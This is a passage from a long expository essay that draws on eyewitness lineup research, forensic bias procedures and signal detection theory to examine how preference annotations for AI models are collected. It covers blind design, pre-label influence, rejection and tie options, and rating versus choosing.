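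The extra suspect picks come mainly from witnesses who would otherwise have chosen a filler. *Phenotypic mismatch between suspects and fillers but not phenotypic bias* calls this the filler-to-suspect shift, and reports that the officer's knowledge doesn't affect how many witnesses pick nobody. Suppose that 100 witnesses see a six-person lineup without the culprit, and 42 of them pick someone. With a blind officer, 7 might pick the innocent suspect and 35 a filler. With an officer who knows which person is the suspect, 14 might pick the suspect and 28 a filler. The witnesses make 42 errors either way, but the officer's hints shift seven of them from fillers, where the police can recognise them as errors, to the innocent suspect, where they can't.

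Hints can also lead witnesses to pick guilty suspects more often, so an officer who doesn't know who the suspect is (a "blind" administrator) may get fewer correct identifications. Kovera and Evelo don't consider this a real loss, because a prompted pick reflects the officer's belief, which the court could have learned from the officer. Greathouse and Kovera (2009), in *Instruction Bias and Lineup Presentation Moderate the Effects of Administrator Knowledge*, measured the trade-off with 234 pairs of administrators and witnesses. They divided the rate at which witnesses picked guilty suspects by the rate at which they picked innocent ones. This ratio was twice as high with blind administrators, so a pick of the suspect was stronger evidence of guilt.

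Gronlund, Mickes and colleagues (2015), in *Conducting an Eyewitness Lineup*, argued that blind lineups owed their reputation more to the success of blind testing in other fields than to experiments on lineups. Results also differ on when blinding matters. A 1999 experiment found that it reduced false picks only when witnesses saw the photographs one at a time, whereas Greathouse and Kovera found the largest effect when witnesses saw them together and the instructions encouraged a choice. Zimmerman, Chorn and colleagues (2017), in *Memory strength and lineup presentation moderate effects of administrator influence*, also found more false picks with photographs shown together when the administrator knew who the suspect was, but only after a week's delay.

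Small samples may explain some of this disagreement. Lindsay and Mah (2021), in *Eyewitness Identification can be Studied in Social Contexts Online with Large Samples*, calculate that researchers need 214 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false picks from 10% to 20%. Zimmerman and colleagues divided 313 pairs among 16 combinations of conditions, or about 20 pairs each. The general finding that officers can steer witnesses is therefore more secure than any findings about when they do.

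### Why silence isn't enough

In *Lineup Administrators' Expectations*, Garrioch and Brimacombe (2001) tested a simpler arrangement, in which the investigating officer runs the lineup but says nothing about the witness's choice. They used 52 pairs of students. One student in each pair watched a film of a theft, and the other showed that student a photo lineup and asked how confident he or she was in the choice. The researchers told some interviewers that the thief was in position 5, the most popular choice in a pilot test, others that he was in position 3, the runner-up, and others that he was in position 6, where the man looked very unlike the rest. A fourth group heard nothing. The thief wasn't in the lineup, so all three positions were false.

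The interviewers were told to give no feedback, yet the witnesses' confidence still varied with what the interviewers believed. *By George, I think you've got it* (Garrioch, 1997), a thesis on the same question, reports that witnesses were more confident when they picked the man the interviewer suspected than when they picked someone who looked like him. In the 2001 study, 80 mock jurors then watched recordings of the witnesses and found them all equally credible.

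An administrator who isn't told which person is the suspect may still infer one from the first witness's choice and then influence the next witness. In *A Problem with Double-Blind Photospread Procedures*, Douglass, Smith and Fraser-Thill (2005) had 50 administrators show photographs to an actor playing a witness, who picked one with either high or low confidence. The administrators then showed the same photographs to a real participant, and the actor's confidence affected whom the participant picked. *Presumed-Blind Lineup Administrators Can Influence Eyewitnesses' Identification Decisions and Confidence* (2021) also found that administrators can influence witnesses in double-blind lineups.

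Lindsay and Mah suggest that the easiest way to make a lineup blind may be to replace the officer with a computer. *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity* quotes a simpler safeguard from that state's jury instructions for when no blind officer is available. The officer should not be able to see the photographs while the witness looks at them.

### The crime-scene print before the suspect's

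A fingerprint examiner resembles an annotator more closely than a witness does. The examiner can look at the evidence and take time over it, and the hints come from the case file instead of an officer's expression. In an early experiment by Itiel Dror and David Charlton, examiners judged pairs of prints again after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* reports that they changed 17% of their judgments. Differences in skill between examiners can't explain this, because each was compared with their own earlier judgments. But some of the changes might have happened anyway, because examiners aren't perfectly consistent. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found similar influences in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines.

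Some laboratories limit these influences with a procedure called linear sequential unmasking. In *Biased and Biasing*, Dror (2025) describes how it works for fingerprints. The examiner studies and documents the print from the crime scene before seeing the suspect's. A smudged line can often be read in two ways, and an examiner who has already seen the suspect's print knows which reading would make a match. The examiner may still revise the first analysis, since the second print can draw attention to a feature that was really there. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains that the procedure restricts these revisions and requires the examiner to record them.

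Information that the examiner needs can also create bias, as the suspect's print does. An expanded version of the procedure therefore sets the order in which the examiner sees all the relevant material. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, the examiner should begin with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. A handwriting expert, for example, examines the disputed document before the suspect's handwriting.

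Dror applies the same principle to people who try to recognise someone in a video of a crime they didn't see. The police should ask them whether they recognise anyone, because asking about a particular person tells them whom to look for. In Detroit, police could have asked the security professional to describe the face in the still before showing her any photographs, and withheld the software's result from her. If she could describe very little, her notes would have shown that any pick had a weak basis.

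Some examiners object that context makes their decisions more accurate. An examiner who takes a confession into account may well be right more often, since a confession does make guilt more likely. But if the jury also hears about the confession, it can end up counting it twice. Suppose the odds of guilt start at 1 to 10, the confession multiplies them by 5, and an ambiguous print should multiply them by 2. The odds are then even, a 50% probability of guilt. But if the examiner calls the print a clear match because of the confession, the jury may multiply by 100 instead of 2, which makes the odds 50 to 1, or about 98%.

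*Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a mathematical model by Bill Thompson that supports this reply. In the model, the risk of convicting an innocent person can rise markedly when irrelevant information lowers the amount of evidence an examiner requires. If the confession is withheld from the examiner, the court can still combine it with an independent judgment of the print. The experiments on context show that there is a problem, but they don't measure how much of it sequential unmasking solves.

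### The witness's own account before the questions

The official 2020 recommendations use a similar order for witnesses, with an interview before the lineup. Police get the witness's description before the six photographs can alter it, and can use it to choose fillers. Kovera and Evelo also want the first officer at the scene to record how well the witness saw the culprit, because a witness who later learns that the suspect is standing trial may remember having a better view than they did.

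Ronald Fisher and Edward Geiselman developed the cognitive interview in the 1980s to get as much information as possible from witnesses. The interviewer asks the witness to picture the scene again and then describe everything in their own words, without interruption. The interviewer asks specific questions later, to follow up on what the witness has mentioned. This order keeps the interviewer's ideas out of the first account, since a question such as "Was the car red?" supplies a possible answer.

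Across 42 studies with nearly 2,500 interviewees, the cognitive interview produced many more correct details than a comparison interview, a difference of 0.87 standard deviations. It also produced more incorrect details, by 0.28 standard deviations. Accuracy was almost the same, with 85% of details correct in cognitive interviews and 82% in comparison interviews. For instance, a comparison interview might yield 41 correct details and 9 wrong ones, and a cognitive interview 57 and 10. An investigator looking for leads would accept the extra error, but it could matter a great deal if it concerned the culprit's face. Because the method combines free recall with other memory aids, these totals don't show how much the order contributes.

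### Hiding the author from the annotator

An annotator usually works at a screen with no equivalent of a police officer in the room, so much of what Lindsay and Mah want for lineups is already in place. The designer can still introduce hints. The new model's answers may always appear on the right, the instructions may mention an expected improvement, or a manager at the data vendor may pass on what the client hopes to find. To prevent this, the designer can remove the models' names, shuffle which side each model's answers appear on, and keep the hypothesis from the managers. These precautions are adapted by analogy from lineups and drug trials. They may fail if annotators recognise a model's style, so the designer could ask annotators at the end which model they thought wrote each answer.

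In the pre-label experiments, telling Schroeder's annotators that the suggestions came from AI made little difference to how helpful they found them, but in the emissions experiment people who admired AI accepted more wrong figures than sceptics did. Naming AI as the source could therefore push admirers and sceptics in opposite directions and leave the average almost unchanged. Participants in these experiments did not choose between two answers by named authors, so the results don't directly measure the effect on preference labels.

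Anyone who interprets the annotators' work may also need to be blind to which model produced each response. According to *Improving Eyewitness-Identification Evidence Through Double-Blind Lineup Administration*, officers who know who the suspect is are more likely to treat a tentative remark as an identification when it is about the suspect than when it is about a filler. A supervisor who settles disputed labels could similarly treat "B is maybe a bit clearer" as a definite preference for B, especially if the supervisor knows that B is the company's new model.

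### Own judgment first, suggestion second

Annotation software could apply sequential unmasking to pre-labels by hiding the model's suggestion until the annotator has labeled the item and the software has saved that label. The annotator could then change the label, and the software would keep both versions. This proposal rests on an analogy with forensic laboratories. A designer could test it by randomly assigning annotators to see the suggestion before or after their first label.

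Comparing the labels annotators give before and after seeing a model's suggestions would show how the suggestions affect accuracy. Suppose annotators get 71 of 100 gold questions right on their own. After seeing the suggestions, they correct 18 mistakes and spoil 6 right answers, which brings them to 83. A developer who saved only the final labels could calculate the 83 but not how many answers had been corrected or spoiled. The first labels are also useful for testing the model on items without a known answer. Suggestions pull an answer key towards the model that made them, so a developer should score that model against labels saved before the suggestions appeared. The final labels might still be better for training.

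Suggestions helped Schulz's experts work faster, but much of the time saved would be lost if they had to label every passage unaided first. The designer could instead use this slower procedure on a random tenth of the items, which is enough to monitor the influence of the suggestions. Recording a first answer may also lead people to defend it because it is theirs. The forensic limit on revisions would make this worse wherever the model is more accurate than the annotator, because it would preserve the annotator's mistakes. For annotation, it seems better to log revisions than to limit them.

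Annotators comparing two answers could write down what a good answer needs before they read either one. If the question is why a treaty failed, they might note that the answer must mention the vote that defeated it. They could then compare the answers on something besides fluency. Writing criteria first could make judgments of poems worse, since a good poem may succeed in a way that nobody thought to list.

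Many annotation forms present a list of possible faults to tick, which resembles a series of closed questions. As in the cognitive interview, the designer could also first ask annotators to say in their own words what is wrong with an answer, and show the list afterwards. This is again an argument by analogy, but if annotators behave like witnesses, they will report more real faults and a few more imaginary ones.

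### When the annotator needs the information

A self-driving car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, use this example to argue that annotators need to know how capable the system is. Suppose the cliff road is worth +1 if the car copes and −1 if it doesn't, while the inland road is worth 0. If the car fails with probability *p*, the cliff road is worth

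(1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p*

on average, so it is the better choice only if *p* is below 0.5. An annotator who assumes perfect driving will prefer the cliff road every time, and training on those preferences could teach a bad driver to take it.

The researchers also prove that if an annotator misjudges the long-term value of one move by δ, the trained system loses at most δ / (1 − γ) in total reward, where γ is the weight given to the next step's reward relative to the present one. With γ at 0.9, the limit is ten times δ. The proof assumes that annotators express their preferences without random error and that training follows those preferences exactly.

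In a simulation, artificial annotators labelled routes across a grid for an agent that could move at random. Their labels usually produced better results when they had the correct belief about how often it did so. When the agent never moved at random, labels based on the correct belief earned it an average of 7.92, compared with 3.47 when the annotators believed it moved at random 50% of the time. When the real rate was 50%, the correct belief earned it −7.36, compared with −8.45 for the belief that it never moved at random. But when the real rate was 10%, annotators who wrongly believed it never moved at random produced better results than those with the correct belief, 3.11 against 1.47.

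Dandekar and colleagues then tested whether beliefs change the preferences of real people. After quality checks and balancing, they analysed three groups of 46 people. One group first watched a car obey the traffic laws and overtake safely, another watched a car drift across lanes and crash, and the third watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of videos showing legal driving, one faster and one more cautious. People who had seen the crash favoured caution more than those who had seen the good driving (*p* = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the third. The analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence. The crash video lowered people's opinion of the car, but it may also have made them think about danger in general.

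The researchers recommend telling annotators about a system's known limits, or showing them its recent behaviour. This doesn't conflict with hiding the name of the model that wrote an answer, because a car's ability affects which route is better for it to learn, whereas a poem's quality doesn't depend on who wrote it. To decide what else to withhold, a designer can ask whether the information would change the correct label or only the annotator's expectation of it.

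Annotators need sources to judge factual claims. Without a reliable reference, an annotator checking the drug dose a chatbot has given can judge only whether the answer sounds right. But starting with the passage the chatbot cites can bias the annotator, because the chatbot may have chosen it to support its answer. Following the forensic order, the annotator would look up the dose in an independent reference, record a verdict, and then open the chatbot's citation and log any change to the verdict.

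People don't always use the information they are given. The emissions annotators had the definitions on their screens but didn't always use them. A designer could ask annotators to write down which figure a definition calls for before showing them the model's suggestion.

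## What is lost when a person must choose one of the options?

A witness who gets no hint from the officer can still make a mistake by assuming that the culprit must be in the lineup. Even if he isn't, one of the six people will look more like him than the others do. An annotator who must choose one of two answers has a similar problem when both are bad.

### The closest face

Wells and colleagues distinguish two ways a witness can judge a lineup. In a relative judgment, the witness picks the member who looks most like the culprit. In an absolute judgment, the witness compares each face with their memory of the culprit and picks one only if the match is good enough. A purely relative judgment always ends in a pick, so it is always wrong when the culprit is not in the lineup (a target-absent lineup).

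In 1993 Wells published a test of how witnesses choose from a lineup. Two hundred people saw a staged crime and were told that the culprit might or might not be in the lineup. Some then saw six photographs, including the culprit's. Others saw only the other five.

| Whom the witnesses picked | Culprit's photograph included | Culprit's photograph removed |
|---|---|---|
| The culprit | 54% | – |
| Member 2 | 13% | 38% |
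| One of the other four | 12% | 30% |
| Nobody | 21% | 32% |

Removing the culprit from the lineup raised the share of witnesses who picked nobody from 21% to only 32%. The share would have risen to 75% if the witnesses who picked the culprit would have accepted nobody else. Judging by the difference between the groups, about four in five of those who correctly picked the culprit would have picked an innocent person in his absence.

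Wells had earlier tried to screen out such witnesses by showing a blank lineup, made up entirely of fillers, before the real one. People who picked nobody from the blank lineup made far fewer false identifications from the real one than people who had picked a filler. They also did better than people who had never seen a blank lineup.

An easier remedy is to tell witnesses that the culprit may not be in the lineup. In a 1981 experiment, Roy Malpass and Patricia Devine led some witnesses to believe that he was in the lineup and gave them a form with no place to answer "none of the above". They told others that he might not be there and added that option to the form. When the culprit was absent, 78% of the first group picked somebody, compared with 33% of the second. When he was present, 87% of the warned witnesses still picked him. Malpass and Devine changed the instruction and the form together,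 so their results can't show how much each contributed.

Nancy Steblay pooled the research on this instruction in 1997 and found that it reduced picks from target-absent lineups but did not affect correct picks of the culprit. This result is surprisingly good, because a warning that makes witnesses more cautious should make some of them reject the culprit too.

### A signal and a criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate caution from ability, explains why. *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field* (Wixted and Mickes, 2025) applies a simple version of it to lineups. Each face gives the witness a signal, which is how strongly the face matches the witness's memory of the culprit. Signals from innocent people, whether suspects or fillers, vary around an average of 0. Signals from culprits vary by the same amount around a higher average.

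The witness finds the face with the strongest signal and picks it if that signal passes a criterion, the strength they require before choosing. Otherwise, the witness picks nobody. Stricter criteria separate confident picks from hesitant ones.

Discriminability, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations:

d′ = (average signal from culprits − average signal from innocent people) / standard deviation

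If d′ is 0, culprits look no more familiar than innocent people. If it is 2, the average culprit looks more familiar than about 98% of innocent people. Telling witnesses to be careful can raise the criterion without changing d′.

In a fair six-person lineup without the culprit, the chance that the witness picks the innocent suspect is

(1 − Φ(c)⁶) / 6

where c is the criterion and Φ(c) is the share of innocent faces whose signals fall below it. The witness picks nobody only if all six signals fall below c. Otherwise each of the six people is equally likely to have the strongest signal. The table shows what the model predicts for witnesses with a d′ of 2 who differ only in their criterion.

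| Criterion | Pick a guilty suspect | Pick an innocent suspect | First rate divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 73% | 11% | 7 |
| 1.5 | 64% | 6% | 11 |
| 2.0 | 48% | 2% | 23 |

The strictest witnesses make the fewest false picks, and their picks are the strongest evidence of guilt. But they are no better than the others at telling culprits from innocent people, and they miss half the culprits. Caution alone more than triples the ratio in the last column. Greathouse and Kovera found that this ratio doubled with blind administrators, so their result can't show that the witnesses became better at telling culprits from innocent people.

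On this model, a warning that only made witnesses more cautious would reduce correct picks. Steblay found no such reduction, so either the warning also helps witnesses tell the culprit from innocent people, or the reduction was too small for those experiments to detect.

The model also provides another explanation for Wells's removal experiment. Witnesses with a low criterion may compare each face with their memory and still pick member 2 when the culprit is removed, because member 2's signal also exceeds that criterion. The experiment shows that many witnesses accept a poor match, but they may still have a standard.

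### Together or one at a time?

In 1985 R. C. L. Lindsay and Wells proposed the sequential lineup as a way to prevent relative judgments. The witness sees one photograph at a time and decides on it before seeing the next, whereas in a simultaneous lineup the witness sees all the photographs together. A witness in a sequential lineup can't know whether a better likeness is still to come, and so has to rely more on memory. By 1998 several experiments had favoured the sequential lineup, and Wells and colleagues called the evidence "rather impressive".

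The sequential lineup often produced fewer correct picks as well as fewer false ones, which made the comparison hard to settle. Researchers usually relied on the ratio of the two rates, as a large review did in 2011. Mickes, Flowe and Wixted (2012), in *ROC analysis of eyewitness memory*, compared the procedures at equal levels of caution. They counted only the most confident picks, then added less confident ones step by step, and plotted the rate of correct picks against the rate of false picks at each step. To their surprise, the simultaneous lineup did better, giving more correct picks for the same rate of false ones.

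*Policy Regarding the Sequential Lineup Is Not Informed by Probative Value* reports the same pattern in other studies of this kind, in which witnesses who saw sequential lineups were more cautious and worse at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones. *Measuring lineup fairness from eyewitness identification data* reports that such studies have found simultaneous lineups either better than sequential ones or equally good.

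Wixted and Mickes compared a field study with a laboratory study of similar design. In the field study, 348 witnesses to robberies in Houston saw double-blind lineups. Nobody knew for certain which suspects were guilty, so the researchers estimated d′ by fitting a model to the numbers of suspect picks, filler picks and rejections. It was 2.93 for simultaneous lineups and 2.03 for sequential ones, with the same criteria for both. Under the model, these values imply that witnesses would pick a guilty suspect 91% of the time from a simultaneous lineup and 70% of the time from a sequential one, and an innocent suspect 8% of the time from either.

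The laboratory study, by Ayala and colleagues, had 6,230 participants and a known culprit. d′ was 1.96 for simultaneous lineups and 1.69 for sequential ones. When the culprit was present, 64% of witnesses picked him from a simultaneous lineup and 56% from a sequential one. The estimated rate of picking an innocent suspect was about 7% in both formats.

One explanation is that seeing the faces together shows witnesses which features to ignore. If all six men have a goatee, the goatee can't help identify the culprit, and a witness who sees them together can concentrate on the eyes or the jaw. *Enabling witnesses to actively explore faces and reinstate study-test pose* calls this diagnostic feature detection theory. If so, comparing the faces can improve a judgment, as long as the witness still asks whether the best match is good enough.

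Some of the difference between the formats may come from a stopping rule rather than from memory. Many laboratory sequential lineups end at the first pick, so if a filler passes the criterion before the culprit appears, the witness never sees the culprit. With a d′ of 2 and a criterion of 1, this rule alone lowers correct picks from 73% to 57% in the model and leaves false picks of the suspect at 11%. *ROC curve analyses of eyewitness identification decisions* simulates sequential lineups with and without the rule and compares them with simultaneous ones. The rule can't explain Wixted and Mickes's results, because witnesses in both their studies saw every photograph.

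Wells and other critics replied in *ROC analysis of lineups obscures information* that the newer method doesn't measure underlying discriminability or control for caution, and reported that Wixted and Mickes conceded both points. They also objected that the method reduces three possible responses (picking the suspect, a filler or nobody) to two. Picking a filler and picking nobody each give some evidence that the suspect is innocent, but the curves don't separate these two responses. Other critics suspected that something about the Houston lineups had made innocent suspects stand out. Wixted and Mickes answered that 48 people who had only the witnesses' descriptions picked out the suspects no more often than chance, and that a model that allowed for this bias gave the same estimates.

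The d′ estimates use all three responses, but they depend on the model being right, and the Houston sample was small. The laboratory percentages are stronger evidence because they show, without relying on a model, that simultaneous lineups produce more correct picks at the same rate of false ones. The best reading is that simultaneous lineups are at least as good as sequential ones and probably somewhat better. The International Association of Chiefs of Police doesn't recommend either format over the other. About two-thirds of the agencies surveyed by the National Policing Institute didn't know that sequential lineups had not outperformed simultaneous ones in recent research.

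### Two bad answers

Witnesses in both kinds of lineup may pick nobody, but an annotator who must choose between two answers has no such option. A forced choice involves no criterion, which has the advantage that harsh and lenient annotators give the same label if they agree on which answer is better. However, the label doesn't record whether the better answer was good enough.

The Bradley-Terry formula can't recover this information, because it uses only the difference between two scores. Scores of 4 and 3 give the same probability, 0.73, as scores of −3 and −4. Statisticians must fix the zero point of the scale by convention. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026), for example, makes all the scores add up to zero. If every answer in a collection were terrible, the least terrible would then have positive scores.

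This may not matter if the developer only wants a model to improve. A model can learn from two wrong answers if one is less wrong, as Lambert points out. It matters when a system has to decide whether any of its answers is fit to send. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, propose letting annotators reject every answer and giving the rejection option a score of zero. With two answers, the formula becomes

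P(reject both) = 1 / (1 + e^r(A) + e^r(B))

and the probability of choosing A is e^r(A) divided by the same sum. For scores of 4 and 3, annotators reject both answers about 1% of the time. For scores of −3 and −4, they reject both 94% of the time. Among those who do choose, 73% still prefer the first answer in each case. The new option therefore adds a fixed zero point without changing the ranking.

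Rho and Lee tested the idea with simulated annotators. A program that detects positive and negative sentiment scored pairs of continuations of film reviews, and the researchers added random noise to imitate human inconsistency. They trained a reward model on 10,000 of the resulting choices, then used it to select the best continuation for each of 1,000 new prompts. With one continuation per prompt, it accepted 104 that were unacceptable. With 32 to choose from, it accepted 210, even though the average quality of its selections rose.

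The lineup model shows why more options can produce more errors. At a criterion of 1.5, the chance that at least one innocent face passes is 7% with one face, 34% with six, and 89% with 32. Rho and Lee therefore made the reward model stricter as the number of continuations grew. This reduced unacceptable selections from 210 to 63 and lowered average quality only slightly. No people took part, so the experiment shows what a rejection option could achieve if annotators behaved as the formula assumes.

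### When people may reject both

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examines votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for one answer, for a tie or for "both are bad". Between May 2023 and August 2024, 17.0% of votes were "both are bad" and 18.7% were ties. If visitors had been forced to choose one answer, more than a third of the votes would have recorded preferences that the voters didn't express.

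The researchers assume that people reject both answers when the better one falls below a threshold, which is the lineup rule applied to two answers. To find out whether the threshold had moved, they analysed 1,260,967 votes on pairs of models that stayed the same throughout. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had enough votes in both years to compare directly, and the share rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

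The voters' choices between the models were more stable. The stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner showed no trend from January to August 2024, although it had fallen in 2023, when there were far fewer votes. We would expect this pattern if the voters' criterion changed but their discriminability stayed the same. It also fits Rho and Lee's formula, in which people's readiness to reject both answers doesn't affect the odds that they prefer one to the other.

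The same voters became harsher over time, by 1.90 points a month, so a change in who was voting can't explain the whole rise in harshness. People who joined later were also harsher from their first vote. The rise persisted on easy questions in English, but the data didn't include the text of the prompts, so harder questions may still account for some of it. Voters may also have noticed more faults because they read more closely, not because they demanded more from the answers, and we can't tell which from the votes.

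Under either explanation, a vote of "both are bad" was a milder criticism in August 2024 than in May 2023. To correct for this, Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly drift from votes on other models and subtracted it from the votes on the model in question. The average rise fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A developer could make the same correction by having annotators keep judging a few answers that never change.

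Written instructions can also set the criterion for rejecting both responses. Annotators for NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) could answer "Neither response is valid", but only for egregious failures. If both responses did what the prompt asked without a critical error, the annotators had to choose one. Rejections may still go unused after they are collected. According to Rho and Lee, the makers of the previous HelpSteer set removed such items before training.

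Two experiments on witnesses could be adapted to test annotators. A designer could give all annotators the option of rejecting both answers, but tell only a random half that some pairs contain no acceptable answer. This would separate the effects of the warning and the option, which Malpass and Devine changed together. The designer could also repeat Wells's removal experiment by showing some annotators one correct answer and two wrong ones, and others only the two wrong ones. If the second group mostly picked a wrong answer, many of the first group's correct choices would be weak evidence that the annotators had recognised a good answer.

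### What does a tie mean?

Annotators may call a tie because both answers are excellent, because both are useless or because they can't tell which is better. Many AI leaderboards use rating systems from chess, which treat a tie as evidence that two models are equally strong and move their ratings closer together. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on about 160,000 votes from three public collections, in which 30–40% of votes were draws. Ignoring draws when updating the ratings improved predictions of later votes, including draws, by 0.5% to 3% on average, depending on the rating system.

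Draws depended more on the question than on the models. They were 37% more likely than usual on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, while the gap between the two models' ratings made almost no difference. But the draws in these collections probably include "both are bad" votes, since ties and "both are bad" votes together make up 36% of the votes Chen and colleagues counted. If so, some draws came from people who were satisfied with both answers and others from people who were satisfied with neither.

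Removing the tie option doesn't solve the problem. *SoliReward* (2025), a paper on reward models for video, warns that annotators forced to choose between two similar items break the tie subjectively, which adds noise. It also notes that a tie option needs its own threshold, which is hard to standardise. In terms of the lineup model, each annotator has a criterion for how large a difference must be before they judge one item better than the other.

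"Unsure" is a clearer answer than "tie" because it describes the annotator, not the items. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026), 480 people looked at images of digits and answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit from 0 to 9. They could therefore say that an image was certainly not a 3 but might be a 4 or a 9, or reject all ten if they thought it wasn't a digit. On average, 14% of the people who judged an ordinary handwritten digit were unsure at least once, compared with 42% for images that a program had made deliberately ambiguous.

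The researchers then trained small image classifiers either on the most popular answer for each image or on the full spread of answers. Classifiers trained on the full spread were usually more accurate, and their stated probabilities matched human uncertainty better, especially on difficult images. Accuracy changed little whether "unsure" counted as much as "yes" or half as much. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from keeping more than one answer. Since every annotator had the "unsure" option, the experiment can't show what the option itself added.

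### Choosing between answers or rating each one

A designer can ask annotators to rate each answer alone instead of adding options to a choice. According to Lambert, developers usually train on choices and keep any ratings as additional information. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected both kinds of judgment on the same answers. In some tasks, annotators rated an answer from 1 to 7, and in others they chose the better of two answers or called them equal. The researchers then checked whether annotators also chose the answer with the higher rating.

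In 500 comparisons by people, ratings and choices gave the same verdict only 41% of the time. Most of the disagreements were partial, with one format producing a tie and the other a winner (45% of all comparisons). The two formats favoured opposite answers in 14%. Ratings produced more ties than choices did, partly because annotators gave many answers the top mark of 7 and so could not rate a better answer any higher.

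Some of the disagreement would have occurred without a change of format. Bansal and colleagues found that a fourth annotator's choices matched the majority of three others only 63% of the time, even with half credit when just one side had said "equal". They also found that conflicts were more common when the two answers were close in quality.

Whether people choose between answers or rate them can still affect which model appears better. The researchers trained one reward model on choices by GPT-3.5 and another on its ratings, and used each to select the best of 64 answers. People then judged the selected answers against those of an older OpenAI model. When they judged by choosing, the choice-trained reward model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained one by 5.3. When they judged by rating, the gains were 4.3 and 5 points. The choice-trained model's advantage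 disappeared, but the rating-trained model's lead was too small to mean much.

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test of the two methods by having the same experts use both on the same 150 Chinese paintings. The experts rated each painting from 1 to 5 on qualities such as brushwork and composition, and also compared paintings in pairs. On a scale where 1 means that all the experts rank the paintings identically, their agreement was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Agreement was still higher for comparisons when the researchers equalised the number of judgments. As with the simultaneous lineup, people put things in order more reliably when they could see them together, although agreement among experts is not the same as accuracy.

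The comparisons alone couldn't show how good a painting was or put landscapes on the same scale as portraits. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the comparisons to order the paintings and anchored the scale with those whose ratings the experts agreed on. Two statistical methods for turning the comparisons into scores then gave nearly identical results. Without the anchors, the average difference between the methods was almost twice as large.

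The experts made 45,900 judgments for the full comparisons but only 3,750 for the ratings. For preference labels, annotators could combine the two with less work by saying which answer is better and then whether that answer is good enough to send to a user. This would add one judgment per pair, and the annotator would already have read both answers. The proposal is based on an analogy with a lineup in which the witness finds the closest face and may still reject it. Annotators might feel bound to approve an answer they have just chosen, so a designer should also ask a separate group to judge the same answers without choosing between them first.

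## How do known wrong answers reveal guessing?

An annotator who picks answer A may have read both answers closely or clicked at random, and the label looks the same either way. Similarly, a witness who picks a face from a lineup may have recognized it or guessed. Police and AI companies therefore include faces or items about which they already know the truth, so that some guesses show up as mistakes.

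### Why a lineup needs fillers

Jennifer Thompson picked Ronald Cotton from a set of photographs as the man who had raped her. He spent more than ten years in prison before DNA cleared him. The real attacker, Bobby Poole, wasn't in the photographs. Every man in them was a suspect, so any pick would have given the police someone to charge. Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, compare such a lineup to a multiple-choice test on which every answer counts as right.

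The standard advice is to use one suspect and at least five fillers. If 60 witnesses guess from a lineup of six suspects, all 60 guesses incriminate somebody. If they guess from a fair lineup with one suspect and five fillers, about 50 guesses fall on fillers and only 10 on the suspect. The filler picks therefore show roughly how many guesses hit the suspect:

guesses that land on the suspect ≈ filler picks / 5

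In the studies of real witnesses that Kovera cites, nearly 40% of the witnesses who picked someone picked a filler. So out of 100 picks, about 40 fall on fillers and 60 on suspects. If guesses spread evenly across the lineup, about 8 of those 60 suspect picks are also guesses.

How many of the eight guesses land on an innocent person depends on how often the police suspect the wrong person. The Psychonomic Society's *Psychological science can now tell us how many innocent suspects* describes a signal detection model that estimates this rate from witnesses' picks and confidence. The model correctly estimated that 50% of laboratory lineups contained the culprit, and it put the figure for a set of Houston lineups at only 35%. At that rate, at least five of the eight guesses would fall on innocent suspects.

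In laboratory lineups without the culprit, researchers can estimate the risk to an innocent suspect by dividing the percentage of witnesses who pick someone by the number of faces. If 42% of witnesses pick someone from a lineup of six, the estimated risk is 7%. *Estimation of eyewitness error rates in fair and biased lineups* (Fitzgerald, Tredoux and Juncu, 2023) compared this method with one that divides by the number of plausible faces. If only three of the six men, including the suspect, fit the description, the second method gives an estimate of 14%.

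### Can someone who never saw the crime pick the suspect?

Psychologists check whether a lineup's fillers are plausible with a mock-witness test, the control group that Courtney's lineup lacked. In a fair six-person lineup, about one in six people who know only the description should pick the suspect.

The University of Texas at El Paso guide *Evaluating Lineups You Or Others Have Created* recommends choosing mock witnesses of the same ethnicity as the real witness. In an early test in 1973, Anthony Doob and Hershel Kirshenbaum told their mock witnesses only that the real witness had called the offender "very good looking". The guide suggests that mock witnesses who know only the type of crime, and have no description of the offender, can probably detect the worst lineups.

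In UTEP's worked example, 48% of mock witnesses picked the suspect. A lineup's functional size is the number of mock witnesses divided by the number who picked the suspect, which here is 1 / 0.48, or about 2.1. This lineup therefore protected the suspect little more than a lineup with a single good filler would have. A related measure, effective size, estimates how many lineup members are plausible choices, regardless of which one is the suspect.

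Steblay and Wells (2020), in *Assessment of Bias in Police Lineups*, showed 190 real lineups from four American cities to 550 mock witnesses and added results from four other field studies. In 149 (41%) of the combined 365 lineups, the suspect drew significantly more picks than chance would produce, and in another 20%, significantly fewer. The police in these studies knew that researchers were collecting the lineups, and many had training in how to build them, so ordinary lineups may well be worse.

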